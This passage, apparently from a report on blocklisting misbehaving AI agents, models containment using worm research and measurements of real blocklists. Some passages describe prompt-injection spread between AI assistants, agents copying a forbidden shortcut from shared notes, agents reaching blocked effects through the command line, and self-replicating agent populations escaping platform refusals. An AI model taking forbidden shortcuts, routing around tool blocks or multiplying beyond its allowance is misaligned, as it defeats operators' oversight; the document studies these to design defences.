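The researchers first simulated an ideal system, in which every machine enforces the block and receives updates at the same moment, and tried two kinds of block. In address blocking, a form of instance listing, defenders list the network addresses of infected machines, and everyone ignores probes from them. In signature blocking, which the researchers call content filtering, defenders identify a pattern in the data the worm sends and discard anything that contains it, whoever sent it. This corresponds to version listing, though a signature can match just part of the data, so it tolerates small changes that would defeat a file hash.

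With address blocking, defenders have to notice and list each infected machine separately, and each one infects others until they do. If that takes R seconds, a machine that infects β others per second infects about βR in total, which is the worm's reproduction number. When R is 10 minutes, this number is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one machine ends after about two infected machines on average, including the first. At 20 minutes the number is 1. At 30 minutes it is 1.5, and the outbreak grows.

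The simulation gave the same limit. Address blocking kept the Code Red worm to under 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Infections rose steeply as the reaction time increased from 20 to 30 minutes, and when it was two hours or more, the worm reached every vulnerable machine within the day.

With signature blocking, there is a single delay, counted from the first infection. The worm spreads freely until the signature takes effect and then stops everywhere, so the signature has to take effect before the worm reaches 1%. In the simulations, that limit was two hours. This is shorter than the average of 2 hours and 40 minutes, probably because the block also had to work against worms that happened to spread faster than average.

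Two hours is six times the allowance for address blocking, but address blocking can start sooner. A defender can list a machine for its behaviour alone, while a signature requires someone to analyse the worm first. In the tallyfetch example, comparing the two versions took half an hour. An operator could reasonably list the first few offending machines individually while an analyst works on the version listing.

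If tallyfetch had spread like Code Red, no enforcement point in the example would have met the 20-minute limit. The registry (74 minutes) and the cloud provider (118 minutes) would have met the two-hour limit, but the Brazilian gateway (almost 15 hours) would have missed it. PyPI removed the bad Microsoft and LiteLLM releases quickly enough to meet the two-hour limit, but not the 20-minute one. If an international list passes through copies that update hourly, copying alone could take up the two hours.

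The real Code Red spread more slowly than the simulated one. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the same equation to measurements of the outbreak and found that each infected server infected about 1.8 others an hour, or one every 33 minutes. The difference comes from the probe rate. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) uses 358 probes a minute, about six a second, and with that figure the formula also gives 1.8 an hour. The internet measurement group CAIDA reports even slower growth, with a doubling time of 37 minutes. Address blocking might therefore have stopped the real worm with a reaction time of half an hour or so, but no defenders in 2001 were that fast, and they had no shared list of infected machines.

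Signature blocking loses its advantage if the copies differ from each other. Moore and colleagues explain in a footnote that a polymorphic worm, which regularly changes its own code, has no single signature. In the extreme case, every infected machine sends out a different version, so each signature stops only one machine, as an address does, and the limit falls from two hours to 20 minutes. If tallyfetch changed one byte of itself at every installation, a list of versions by file hash would need 4,000 entries for 4,000 agents, as many as a list of instances.

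Defenders may be able to recover some of the advantage by listing something that all the copies must share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack on personal AI assistants in which every infected assistant sends its documents through the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of the malicious instructions. Listing that server's address would interrupt all the copies at once, even if each assistant words its instructions differently. An attacker could respond by renting several servers or by using a less reliable form of the attack that needs no server.

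### Faster worms

In the formula, the time available is inversely proportional to the probe rate, so a worm that probes ten times as fast leaves defenders about a tenth of the time. The victim intervals, doubling times and 12-second limit in this table come from the formula. The other limits come from the simulations by Moore and colleagues. The limits in the first row keep infection below 1% after 24 hours, and those for 100 probes keep it to 10%.

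| Probes a second | New victim every | Doubling time | Limit for address blocking | Limit for signature blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 83 seconds | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 seconds | 8 seconds | About 12 seconds | 2 minutes |

Moore and colleagues treated the fastest worms as a future threat, but by January 2003 a worm had appeared that was as fast as the one in the last row. Slammer, which attacked database servers, doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, spread worldwide in about ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 machines, according to NANOG's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (2003), a mailing-list announcement for network operators. CAIDA adds that Slammer reached its full probing rate in about three minutes, after which parts of the network lacked the capacity for it to grow further.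 A gateway downloading its list every five minutes would probably have received the entry after the worst of the spread. Even a notice pushed out within seconds would have helped only if it had been sent without first verifying the report.

Worms could spread even faster if they did not have to guess where vulnerable machines are. Staniford and colleagues describe a worm whose author collects 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets beforehand. Each time the worm infects a machine, it gives the new copy half of its remaining list, so the copies never try the same targets. The researchers estimated that a worm with a complete list of vulnerable machines could infect them all in tens of seconds. An attacker could also use the proposed public registries to locate agents.

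A large number of targets gives defenders little extra time, because the time to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population. If a worm infects at a fixed rate, doubling the number of targets adds only one doubling time. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* estimates the spreading time for Code Red at about seven hours, using the measured rate of 1.8 victims an hour.

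Defenders can also slow the worm down, which requires no list. *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) proposes limiting how many new machines a computer may contact in a given time. The Nimda worm tried to contact about 400 new web servers a second, while an ordinary computer contacts one a second at most. A limit of one a second would slow Nimda 400-fold, so a day's spread would take over a year. The same limit would stretch the simulated Code Red's time between victims from 20 minutes to more than three hours, giving a list operator ten times as long to react.

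*Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes a method for network hardware to cut off a probing machine after fewer than ten probes, with few mistakes. Code Red needed about 11,930 probes to find each victim, so a machine stopped after ten would infect 0.0008 others on average. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) also designs an automatic block, which stops a worm in its early stages. The design is based on a branching process, a model in which each infection causes a random number of new infections.

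Limits on how quickly a computer can contact new machines work against worms because an infected computer behaves so differently from an ordinary one. But a legitimate AI agent comparing prices may contact hundreds of new services in a few minutes, so a limit strict enough to slow a harmful agent could also make many useful ones impractical.

### When some networks or countries stay out

Moore and colleagues next dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They placed 338,652 vulnerable machines on a map of 11,582 networks, built from routing data for the day Code Red struck, and gave signature blocking the two-hour reaction time that had worked in the ideal case. When the customer networks in a randomly chosen 75% of the mapped networks filtered the worm at their borders, it still infected more than 25% of vulnerable machines, roughly what one would expect if the remaining quarter could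 infect each other freely.

Filtering by large internet providers worked much better because they also carry other people's traffic. The ten largest were on about 90% of the routes between vulnerable machines. The worm infected only a minority of machines if the 20 largest filtered it, and less than 5% if the 40 largest did.

The 100 largest networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines, but they could not keep a faster worm, sending 100 probes a second, below 18% infection even if they reacted in less than a second. The worm could still spread over the unblocked routes. A worm that finds a victim every two minutes when nothing stops it will still find one about every three hours with 99% of its routes blocked. At that rate, one infection can grow to more than a thousand in 24 hours.

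*Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2012) reached a similar result by simulating the general flow of malicious traffic across an internet of 10,000 networks, instead of following a particular worm. Malicious traffic fell by more when the 20 largest networks each filtered out 20% of it than when 3,000 randomly chosen networks did the same.

Hofmeyr and colleagues then varied the share of large networks that took part, to represent countries that refuse. Malicious traffic fell by 30% when all of them joined, by 27% when 80% joined and by 21% when 60% did. The second drop in participation therefore reduced the benefit by twice as much as the first. The researchers conclude that the benefit drops off quickly once fewer than three quarters take part.

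For an agent blocklist, participation by the main cloud providers, model hosts and code registries would probably matter more than the number of participating countries. An agent run by someone in a country outside the scheme may still rent computing power from a participating cloud provider, call a model hosted by a participating company and download its code from a participating registry, and any of these could use the list to stop it. A country that stayed out would create a much larger gap if it had its own cloud companies and its people ran downloadable models there. Agents could operate from that country, much as the worm used the unblocked routes, and reach any website elsewhere that didn't check the list.

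Hofmeyr and colleagues modeled who benefits when networks clean up their own customers' outgoing traffic and when they filter what arrives. Cleaning up outgoing traffic helped networks that did nothing as much as it helped those that did the work, so every network has a reason to leave the work to others. When networks filtered incoming traffic, including traffic passing through on its way elsewhere, total malicious traffic fell 2.7 times as much and the networks doing the filtering gained most. Websites that refuse listed agents should therefore be easier to recruit than cloud companies that have to shut down their own customers.

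### The cost in legitimate traffic

Blocking more harmful traffic usually means blocking more harmless traffic too. Hofmeyr and colleagues also simulated the 20 largest networks refusing all traffic from any network with a high share of infected machines. For agents, the equivalent would be listing an entire cloud provider because too many of its customers misbehave.

The best blocking policy depended on whether people would accept losing 2%, 5%, 10% or 15% of legitimate traffic. At 2%, it made little difference which networks were exempt. At 5%, exempting the 20 largest networks worked best, because blocking even one of those cuts off so many innocent users. At 10% and 15%, exempting none worked better. Accepting a 15% loss instead of 10% reduced malicious traffic by only a further 23%. Beyond a certain strictness, blocking more networks made the malicious share of the remaining traffic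 rise again, probably because so much legitimate traffic had gone.

Networks in the model earn money from the traffic they carry, so those that lost traffic because of the blocks grew more slowly than the rest. As the simulated internet grew from 5,000 to 13,000 networks, malicious traffic rose by about 9%. Hofmeyr and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade networks to refuse traffic voluntarily, and that participation would probably have to be mandatory.

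*Beyond the Blacklist* (Edwards, Moore and colleagues, 2012) models the trade-off between speed and mistakes when a search engine removes infected websites from its results. The search engine waits before removing a site so that it can confirm the infection. In each time step, 1% of clean sites become infected, and the owners of 10% of infected sites clean them up. By the paper's formula, removing sites after five steps prevents 59% of visits to infected sites, removing them after ten steps prevents 35%, and removing them after 40 steps prevents less than 2%, because by then almost every owner has already fixed the problem. A slow blocklist would therefore mostly block agents whose owners had already repaired them.

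One proposed alternative to blocking a suspected site is for the search engine to lower its ranking a little at each step. If the engine starts at the first suspicion and cuts the site's traffic by 10% a step, it halves the number of dangerous visits. It can act on weaker evidence because a wrongly suspected site loses only some of its visitors at first. An agent gateway could similarly limit a suspected agent to a few requests a minute while an analyst checks the report.

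Edwards and colleagues point out that a system is easier to abuse when sites can be flagged on little evidence, since a business could make a competitor's site look infected. They also found that, for a given error rate, mistakes do more harm when real infections are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million agents are harmful, and that an automatic check finds them all but also wrongly flags one harmless agent in a thousand. The list would then contain about 1,000 harmless agents and 100 harmful ones, a precision of 9%.

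It might also be hard to tell whether a blocklist was working. A few websites get most of the visits, so one infection on a popular site can outweigh all the others. In the model, the infected share of visits averaged 9% but reached 96% in some runs. One run looked worse than another even though infections were half as common and owners cleaned them up twice as fast. If a few platforms run most agents, a year's results could look bad even though the blocklist worked well, or look good by luck.

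### Where agents differ from worms

A misbehaving agent may not copy itself at all. A poisoned package such as the LiteLLM release spreads because people and programs download it, at a fairly steady rate. LiteLLM usually gets roughly 2,300 downloads a minute, so the bad release could have been downloaded at most about 237,000 times before PyPI removed it. The true number was surely much lower, since many projects install a fixed older version. When downloads are steady, the number of victims grows in proportion to the time before the block, so reacting twice as fast halves it. There is no 20-minute threshold beyond which the block fails.

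Harmful behaviour can also spread between agents without any program copying itself. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent suggest that it spreads like an infection through shared messages and files. An agent stuck on a task decides to take a forbidden shortcut and writes down its plan. Other agents read the plan and continue it, although they would rarely have thought of it themselves, and some pass it on. The researchers tested parts of this account separately and did not observe a whole chain of infection.

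Version listing would not help here, because all the agents are running sound code. Listing the first agent would leave its message where others can read it, so the system's operator would have to remove the message or close the shared channel. Wu and colleagues treat isolating an affected agent as another way to stop the spread. The number of agents each one influences depends on who can read what, so the reproduction number has to be estimated separately for each system.

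Balthrop and colleagues found large differences of this kind between networks of people. To stop a virus that spreads through email address books, defenders would have to protect the best-connected 10% of users. If the virus spreads to everyone a user has recently exchanged messages with, they would have to protect 87%. The 20-minute limit came from random probing, so it may not apply to agents that choose their contacts.

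Agents are easier to stop than worms in one respect, because they need a model to run on, while Code Red needed only its victims' computers. An agent that calls a hosted model stops working when the host closes its account, and one running on a rented machine stops when the cloud company ends the rental. A listing that leads to either step stops the agent itself, whereas listing its address only lets others block it. This advantage is weaker if the agent uses stolen access keys, since somebody has to notice the theft, or if it has installed a downloadable model on a hijacked computer.

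Agents can also switch to a different tool when one is blocked. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list its own tools and sort what they could do into ten kinds of effect, such as changing a file or contacting a person. Only 43 of the 143 tools were visible when the session began. Takashita then worked out that if an operator removed every tool known to produce a given effect, except the command line, the agent could still produce five of the ten effects by typing commands. The other five required credentials that the command line didn't have.

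Takashita found the same weakness in a trading program after planting eight security holes in a copy of it. A list of forbidden words caught two of the holes, while a check that traced everything the code could reach caught all eight. The exact counts may not carry over, because these are one person's systems and the agent classified its own tools. But the result suggests that blocklisting a harmful tool will often leave the agent another way to do the same thing, whereas withdrawing the credential will not.

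### Growing populations of agents

If agents do start other agents, the mathematics of worms applies again, but the limit is on the share of requests the platform approves. Takashita models this as a branching process too. If each agent tries to start eight others and the platform approves each request with a fixed probability, the population dies out when the platform refuses more than seven requests in eight, because each agent then starts fewer than one other on average. In simulations where each agent started an average of 0.9 others, the population always died out. With an average of 1.1, it passed 100,000 agents in 21% of runs.

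A platform could therefore refuse 85% of requests and still fail to contain the agents. The same arithmetic applies to a shared list. If an agent tries hosts in eight countries and two of them ignore the list, it starts two new agents on average even when the other six refuse every request. Takashita found that a cap on total activations worked where refusals did not. When each agent started two others on average, 90% of populations escaped, but a limit of 4,096 total activations contained every one. A single platform can impose such a cap on its own customers, but an international list operator could not count activations on platforms it does not run.

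Researchers have also modelled populations that keep losing members. In *AgentWorm* (2026), an infection persists among agents if they pass it on faster than their operators clean them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, add cooperation. Their population consists of N agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents there. In each period of length τ, the attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and if it does, the population gains κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same period it loses a fraction μ, through shutdowns, spent budgets, revoked permissions and the like. This gives

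τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N), the agents' chance of success, is greater than μ/κ. This chance does not depend on N if the agents work alone, but it rises with N if they share discoveries. Agents that share then die out below a critical population size and multiply above it, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need a 20% success rate to grow in number. Through cooperation, each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so the critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 would see them die out and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number.

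In this model, a blocklist would work by increasing the losses. If listings raised μ by a quarter, so that the agents needed a 25% success rate, the same formula gives a critical size of about 2,900. If the agents learned to avoid detection and μ fell by a quarter, the critical size would drop to about 80. Small changes in how quickly defenders remove agents could therefore greatly change the critical size, but the exact numbers depend on invented inputs. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that the fraction lost stays the same as the population grows, although a large group may be easier to notice.

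They call their model a toy and do not say whether any current population is near such a threshold. To find out, researchers would have to measure how the success rate changes as more agents cooperate. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem, according to Crawley and Tanaka, but its published tests of agents cooperating on security tasks used at most 16.

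## Measurements of blocklists in use

Modeling spread requires realistic figures for how much a blocklist catches and how late. No such figures exist for agents, but researchers have measured how well blocklists work for mail servers, firewalls, browsers and package registries, which have relied on them for years. They usually measure coverage (the share of harmful items that a list contains), overlap (the share of one list's entries that also appear on another), the delay between the first abuse and the listing, and the number of false positives.

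### How much the lists catch

Measuring coverage requires a count of everything harmful, including what the lists missed, and such a count rarely exists. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) found a partial substitute in *Reading the Tea Leaves*. They studied threat-intelligence feeds, which are regularly updated lists of suspicious addresses, files or websites that companies buy or download for free. They collected 47 lists of network addresses and eight of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. Nine of the address lists covered scanners, which are machines that probe the internet for weak spots.

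Scanners are unusual because researchers can count them independently of the blocklists. The University of California, San Diego has a "network telescope", a block of over 16 million addresses that almost nobody uses, so anyone who contacts many of these addresses is probably scanning. Between January and March 2018, the telescope received scans from 20.7 million addresses. The nine lists together held 425,286 addresses in that period, and 363,799 of these were among the 20.7 million, so the lists covered less than 2% of the scanners. They covered only about 10% even of the scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

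The 2% figure probably makes the lists look slightly worse than they are. Many home connections change address regularly, so one machine can appear in the telescope's data several times, and a list's operator might reasonably leave out an address that scanned once and never returned. But a company that bought all nine lists would still have recognised few of the scanners that reached it.

Mail blocklists did much better in an older study by Ramachandran and others, which Li and colleagues cite. The study collected spam in two "spam traps", mailboxes that exist only to receive it. The blocklists missed 35% of the addresses that had sent the spam, and 20% of the spammers were still unlisted after 30 days. Mail blocklists may have an advantage because every mail server constantly receives spam, and many operators report it. An agent that quietly copies a company's files leaves far less evidence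 outside the company.

More recent comparisons suggest that public lists still miss a lot. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that searches social media posts in several languages for signs of new attacks, such as the address of a phishing site. The paper compares the system's results with six public feeds, which lacked 83.0% to 99.6% of what the system had found, depending on the feed. Some of this gap reflects differences in what the feeds are meant to collect. However, of the 1,126 items that appeared in both the system's results and the feeds, the system found only 18.7% first.

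### How rarely the lists agree

Li and colleagues found that lists covering the same kind of threat had few entries in common, which suggests that they don't describe the same population of harmful machines. Among the scanner lists, 73% of addresses were on only one list. The share was 88% for machines that try to guess passwords, and over 97% for spam, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and attacks on software flaws. The eight lists of file hashes overlapped even less. The largest, which came from contributors to Facebook's ThreatExchange, a platform where companies share threat data, held 944,257 hashes. More than 99.99% of them were on none of the other seven lists.

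The result seems to hold in more than one year. Li and colleagues had collected 43 of the same address lists in 2016, and more than 90% of the entries were on only one list then too. Some lists grew or shrank more than tenfold between the two collections.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors and found little overlap. For attacker groups that both vendors tracked, the overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%, according to *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026). Low overlap alone doesn't show whether a second subscription is worth buying, because each feed may hold a lot that the other lacks. The 2026 paper nevertheless takes it as a sign that paid feeds add little coverage.

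*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) tested free lists of harmful domain names on a week of lookups by users of a research and education network in June 2025, to find which lookups the lists would have blocked. Two of the lists, OTX and Malware, had no results in common.

Li and colleagues give several possible reasons why the lists overlap so little. There may be so many harmful addresses and files that each list can only sample them. List operators also collect in different ways, such as setting up decoy machines or taking reports from companies that have been attacked, and attackers don't target everyone equally. This supports pooling lists of agents across countries, because a Brazilian bank and a Japanese hospital would probably notice different agents. It also means that most entries in a pooled list would come from only one contributor.

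### From first abuse to listing

Li and colleagues also used the telescope to measure how long the lists took to add scanners. Most of the scanner lists added an address a median of one to three days after it first scanned the telescope, and the slowest took almost nine days. For lists of file hashes, they measured the delay from the file's first upload to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 70 antivirus programs. These delays varied much more. Three lists had a median delay of zero days, while on another, a quarter of the entries were added more than four and a half years after the first upload.

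Waiting for a second list to confirm an entry adds further delay. Bouwman and colleagues compared two commercial feeds and found that when an item appeared in both, the second vendor added it about a month after the first, on average. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared lists of phishing domains, which host fake login pages. Two well-known lists, PhishTank and OpenPhish, added domains a median of 4.4 and 4.1 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry consortium, had listed them. The averages were much higher, at 168 and 258 days, because some domains took a very long time to appear on the later lists.

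Browser phishing blocklists are the closest older system to an agent blocklist that acts in minutes, because the browser that enforces them is already on the user's computer. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how well they work against real attacks. The team worked with a large financial company whose customers are frequent targets. Many fake login pages load the company's logo or other files from its real website, so the company could see when somebody opened such a page, and often who it was. Between October 2018 and September 2019 the researchers recorded 4.8 million victims' visits to 404,628 phishing addresses.

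The average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first victim, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. About 62% of victims' visits came before detection, so blocking in every browser from the moment of detection could have prevented at most 38% of them. The largest 10% of attacks, which the defences handled especially badly, accounted for 89% of the victims, and some stayed online for as long as nine months.

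These figures cover one company's customers, and only phishing pages that loaded files from other servers. The researchers estimate that they saw 39% of the known phishing hosts aimed at that company. They could not see attackers who copied every file onto their own server, and those attackers may have been more careful in other ways.

*PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) measured how long operators of browser blocklists take to list a phishing site after it is reported. Over nine months, the researchers set up 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites and reported them to the operators. The simplest sites were listed after an average of 55 minutes. Common tricks, such as sending visitors through a link-shortening service, raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made a listing up to 19% less likely. Some sites that showed the fake page only after the visitor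 behaved in a certain way were never listed.

That experiment measured the delay from when a site was reported, while the study of real attacks measured it from the first victim. Comparing the two suggests that detection accounts for most of the delay, at least for simple sites, and that distributing entries faster would save relatively little time. Browser blocklists also have an organisational advantage that an international agent list would lack. Google runs the Safe Browsing list and also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser that enforces it.

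Oest and colleagues also found that a simple change, letting reporters submit evidence such as a screenshot, can speed up the listing of evasive sites. Most blocklists accept a bare web address as a report, and their automated checkers may then see only the harmless page the attacker shows them. An agent list could similarly ask for logs with every report, since an agent that has misbehaved once may behave perfectly when the operator tests it.

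### Wrong listings and shared addresses

Nobody has a complete record of which addresses are harmless, so Li and colleagues counted only obvious mistakes. They looked for addresses that no network was using when the list added them, and for addresses belonging to popular websites or to large delivery networks that host thousands of sites. Of the 47 lists, 33 contained at least one unused address, and in 13 lists these made up more than 1% of new entries. On one spam list the share was 79%, probably on purpose, because some operators list criminals' address blocks before they are used. Twelve lists contained addresses that the internet's standards reserve for private networks or testing, where no outside attacker could be.

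Addresses of popular websites appeared on 21 lists. One list of malware sources included GitHub, another included Dropbox, and a list of password guessers included Microsoft's search engine Bing. A company that blocked everything on those lists would have cut its own staff off from those sites. The counts give only a minimum error rate, since they exclude wrongly listed home users. Larger lists were not clearly better or worse than smaller ones.

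Some hash lists also mistakenly included the hashes of a few well-known harmless programs, such as versions of Microsoft Office and the Windows calculator. Li and colleagues think malware may have injected itself into these programs while they were running, so users blamed the wrong file. Similarly, somebody might report an agent for theft when a poisoned add-on, such as tallyfetch 2.4.1, was responsible.

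A justified listing can also block innocent people. Many internet providers put several customers behind one public address, so if one of them sends spam, a listing blocks them all. Others give an address to a new customer every day or so, so the spammer moves to another address and the next customer is blocked.

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, measured how often blocklists include addresses that are shared by several users or reassigned from one user to another. Over 83 days in 2019 and 2020, they collected 151 public blocklists containing 2.2 million addresses in total. To find shared addresses, they searched BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, for addresses where at least two users answered at the same time. To find reassigned addresses, they used records from RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices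 in volunteers' homes, and picked out devices whose address changed about once a day. About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one that was reassigned daily.

Most shared addresses had only two detectable users, but one had 78. These user counts are minimums, because the method detects only people who use BitTorrent and were online at the time. An office of 300 people sharing one address would not have counted as shared if none of them used BitTorrent. Some entries for shared or changing addresses stayed on a list for all 44 days of the longer measurement period.

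Many network operators knowingly take this risk. In a survey of 65 of them by the same researchers, 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic without any further check. Of the 34 who answered questions about reused addresses, 76% thought dynamic addresses made blocklists less accurate, and 56% thought shared addresses did.

Listing a version of an AI model could block harmless users along with harmful ones, as listing a shared address does, but on a much larger scale. Suppose that three million agents call one hosted model version and that 300 of them are harmful. Listing that version would stop about 10,000 harmless agents for every harmful one. By comparison, Ramanathan and colleagues detected at most 78 users behind any one address. The host knows which customer account each request comes from, so it could close the 300 harmful agents' accounts instead. An outside list operator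 usually can't see the accounts, so it would have to choose between listing the version and asking the host for help.

Ramanathan and colleagues suggest treating shared addresses more gently and listing them separately, so that each network can decide how to handle them. Blocking them all may make sense during a flood of traffic that threatens to take a website down. A mail server could instead use greylisting, temporarily rejecting a message to see whether the sender tries again, as legitimate mail servers do. A blocklist of AI agents could similarly mark entries that cover many owners, and a website might then ask those agents for extra proof of identity.

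Correcting a blocklist also takes time. In 2012, according to Edwards and colleagues, Google needed up to a few hours to retest a website whose owner said it was clean, and the malware warning could take up to 24 more hours to disappear from all search results. Other organisations that had copied Google's entry would have needed longer to correct their own lists.

### Why most listings can be wrong

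In the earlier example, 100 of a million agents were harmful, and a detector that found them all but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless agents had a precision of only 9%. If the detector catches 99% of the harmful agents instead, the list still has about 1,100 entries and the precision stays at 9%.

In general, if p is the share of agents that are harmful, t the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of harmless agents that it flags, then

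precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When harmful agents are rare, (1 − p)f is much larger than pt, so most of the list's entries are mistakes however high t is. In the example, raising t from 99% to 100% adds one correct entry, while halving f removes 500 wrong ones.

If the operator instead lists an agent only after two detectors with these same error rates have independently flagged it, both will catch a harmful agent 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), so 98 of the 100 are listed. Both will wrongly flag a given harmless agent one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001), so about one harmless agent is listed too. The list is then 99% correct, but it misses one more harmful agent than it would with a single detector.

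| Harmful agents per million | Entries after one report | Correct | Entries after two independent reports | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 1% | 11 | 91% |
| 100 | 1,099 | 9% | 99 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,989 | 50% | 981 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 10,890 | 91% | 9,802 | 99.99% |

Researchers have tested detectors on real software in which malicious packages were about as common as in the third row. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a program that checked 91,949 packages on PyPI over 37 days, with its threshold set so that it should flag 0.1% of harmless packages. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, so about 55% of the packages it flagged were malicious. About one package in a thousand was malicious, and the formula predicts 50% at that rate.

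*MalGuard* (2025) reports a higher precision for another detector. It flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025, and human reviewers confirmed 113 of them (78%) as malicious. Most of the 31 false positives were harmless test uploads that used suspicious commands, and six were pranks. Neither study's data show how many malicious packages its detector missed.

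The right threshold also depends on the number of items and on what happens after an alarm. *One Detector Fits All* describes running its program for a large company that used only 1,596 packages, with a threshold that let it flag 10% of harmless ones. This produced 1.24 false alarms a day, which the company's staff could check in a few minutes. The same setting on the whole of PyPI would have produced about 250 a day. An international list covering millions of agents would need a much stricter threshold than any of its members would need for their own systems.

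People publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, GitHub's JavaScript registry, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. GitHub scans every package but has a person confirm each detection before it acts, because a false-positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. GitHub also imports malware advisories without human review, but these have milder consequences than removal from the registry. A list operator could similarly send unreviewed warnings quickly but block only entries that a person has checked.

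The two-report rule depends on the reports being independent. If the two detectors share some training data or rely on the same antivirus program, and the second repeats 10% of the first one's mistakes, about 100 harmless agents get onto the list alongside the 98 harmful ones, and precision drops from 99% to 50%. Independence is also hard to check from outside. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the entries on a small list of password guessers were also on a much larger list, but they could not tell whether one list had copied from the other or both had recorded the same attacks.

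A rule that requires an item to appear on two lists would discard most entries. More than 97% of the botnet, malware, spam and exploit entries that Li and colleagues collected were on only one list, so fewer than 3% would have passed. Those could have waited days or weeks for the second listing. The operator would get a second opinion faster by sending the evidence to another analyst as soon as the first report arrives. Bad evidence can still mislead the analyst, but the operator at least knows that another person has examined it.

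### The npm worm of September 2025

In a package registry, the same organisation keeps the blocklist and enforces it. In September 2025 a self-copying worm called Shai-Hulud spread through one such registry, npm. According to Krebs on Security (2025), when a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access tokens and published what it found in a public GitHub repository. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the token could change and published new versions of them. Anyone who installed one of those versions could then spread the worm further.

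The known timeline runs as follows:

- 14 September, about 17:58 UTC: somebody alters the first npm package, according to Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido.
- 15 September: the worm reaches widely used packages such as ngx-bootstrap, according to the security company SOCRadar.
- 16 September: at least 187 packages are infected. Eriksen says that new versions still appear occasionally but that no new packages have become infected for about six hours. At least 25 of the security firm CrowdStrike's packages were among the victims, and npm removed them quickly.
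- 23 September: CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, puts the total at more than 500 packages. By the time of GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, published the same month, npm had removed over 500 packages and was blocking new uploads that contained known signs of the worm.

The totals may differ because some are of packages and others of versions. A news summary on Briefly lists 195 packages with more than 500 malicious versions, so "500 packages" may mean 500 versions. None of these accounts gives a removal time for each package, so the reaction time is known only as a rough range of days.

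The worm spread much more slowly than the network worms of the early 2000s. If the total had reached 187 by about 06:00 UTC on 16 September, 36 hours after the start, the number of infected packages had doubled about every five hours on average. Growth was probably uneven, since one stolen token could expose 20 packages at once, and the worm could then spread further only when somebody installed one. At that pace, downloading a gateway's blocklist every minute instead of every ten minutes would have made little difference compared with noticing the worm several hours earlier.

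GitHub's block on uploads worked like the signature blocking in the Code Red simulations. Each infected package had its own name, version and hash, so a hash list would have needed an entry for every package, but all the copies contained recognisable pieces of the worm. Removing the infected packages without blocking uploads would have let the worm publish again from any computer that still held a stolen token.

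The signature evidently didn't stop the next version. A second wave in November compromised 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This version could also destroy the files in a user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, describes another wave in December and one in 2026 that began with a badly configured build system instead of a stolen token. Microsoft analysed a later program that spreads through npm in the same way. It can also plant settings files for the coding agent Claude in a victim's projects, which lets it spread from one developer to another.

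GitHub has since changed npm and its own services to slow attackers down without identifying them. In 2026, it began freezing important npm accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address. Package owners can also require a person to approve every new version. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating software, now waits three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes, which it proposes immediately. These delays give detectors time to work, and they also slow worms that nobody has seen before.

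Removal from one place may also leave copies in another. Go programmers usually download code through a proxy, a server that keeps its own copies of code from GitHub and elsewhere. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) tracked a campaign of malicious Go packages and found 390 whose GitHub pages were already gone when the researchers fetched copies from the proxy. In total, at least 1,577 malicious files had reached the proxy before their GitHub pages disappeared. Website certificates, which browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site, have had a similar weakness. An issuer can revoke a stolen certificate immediately, but browsers have often accepted certificates when the issuer's revocation service didn't respond.

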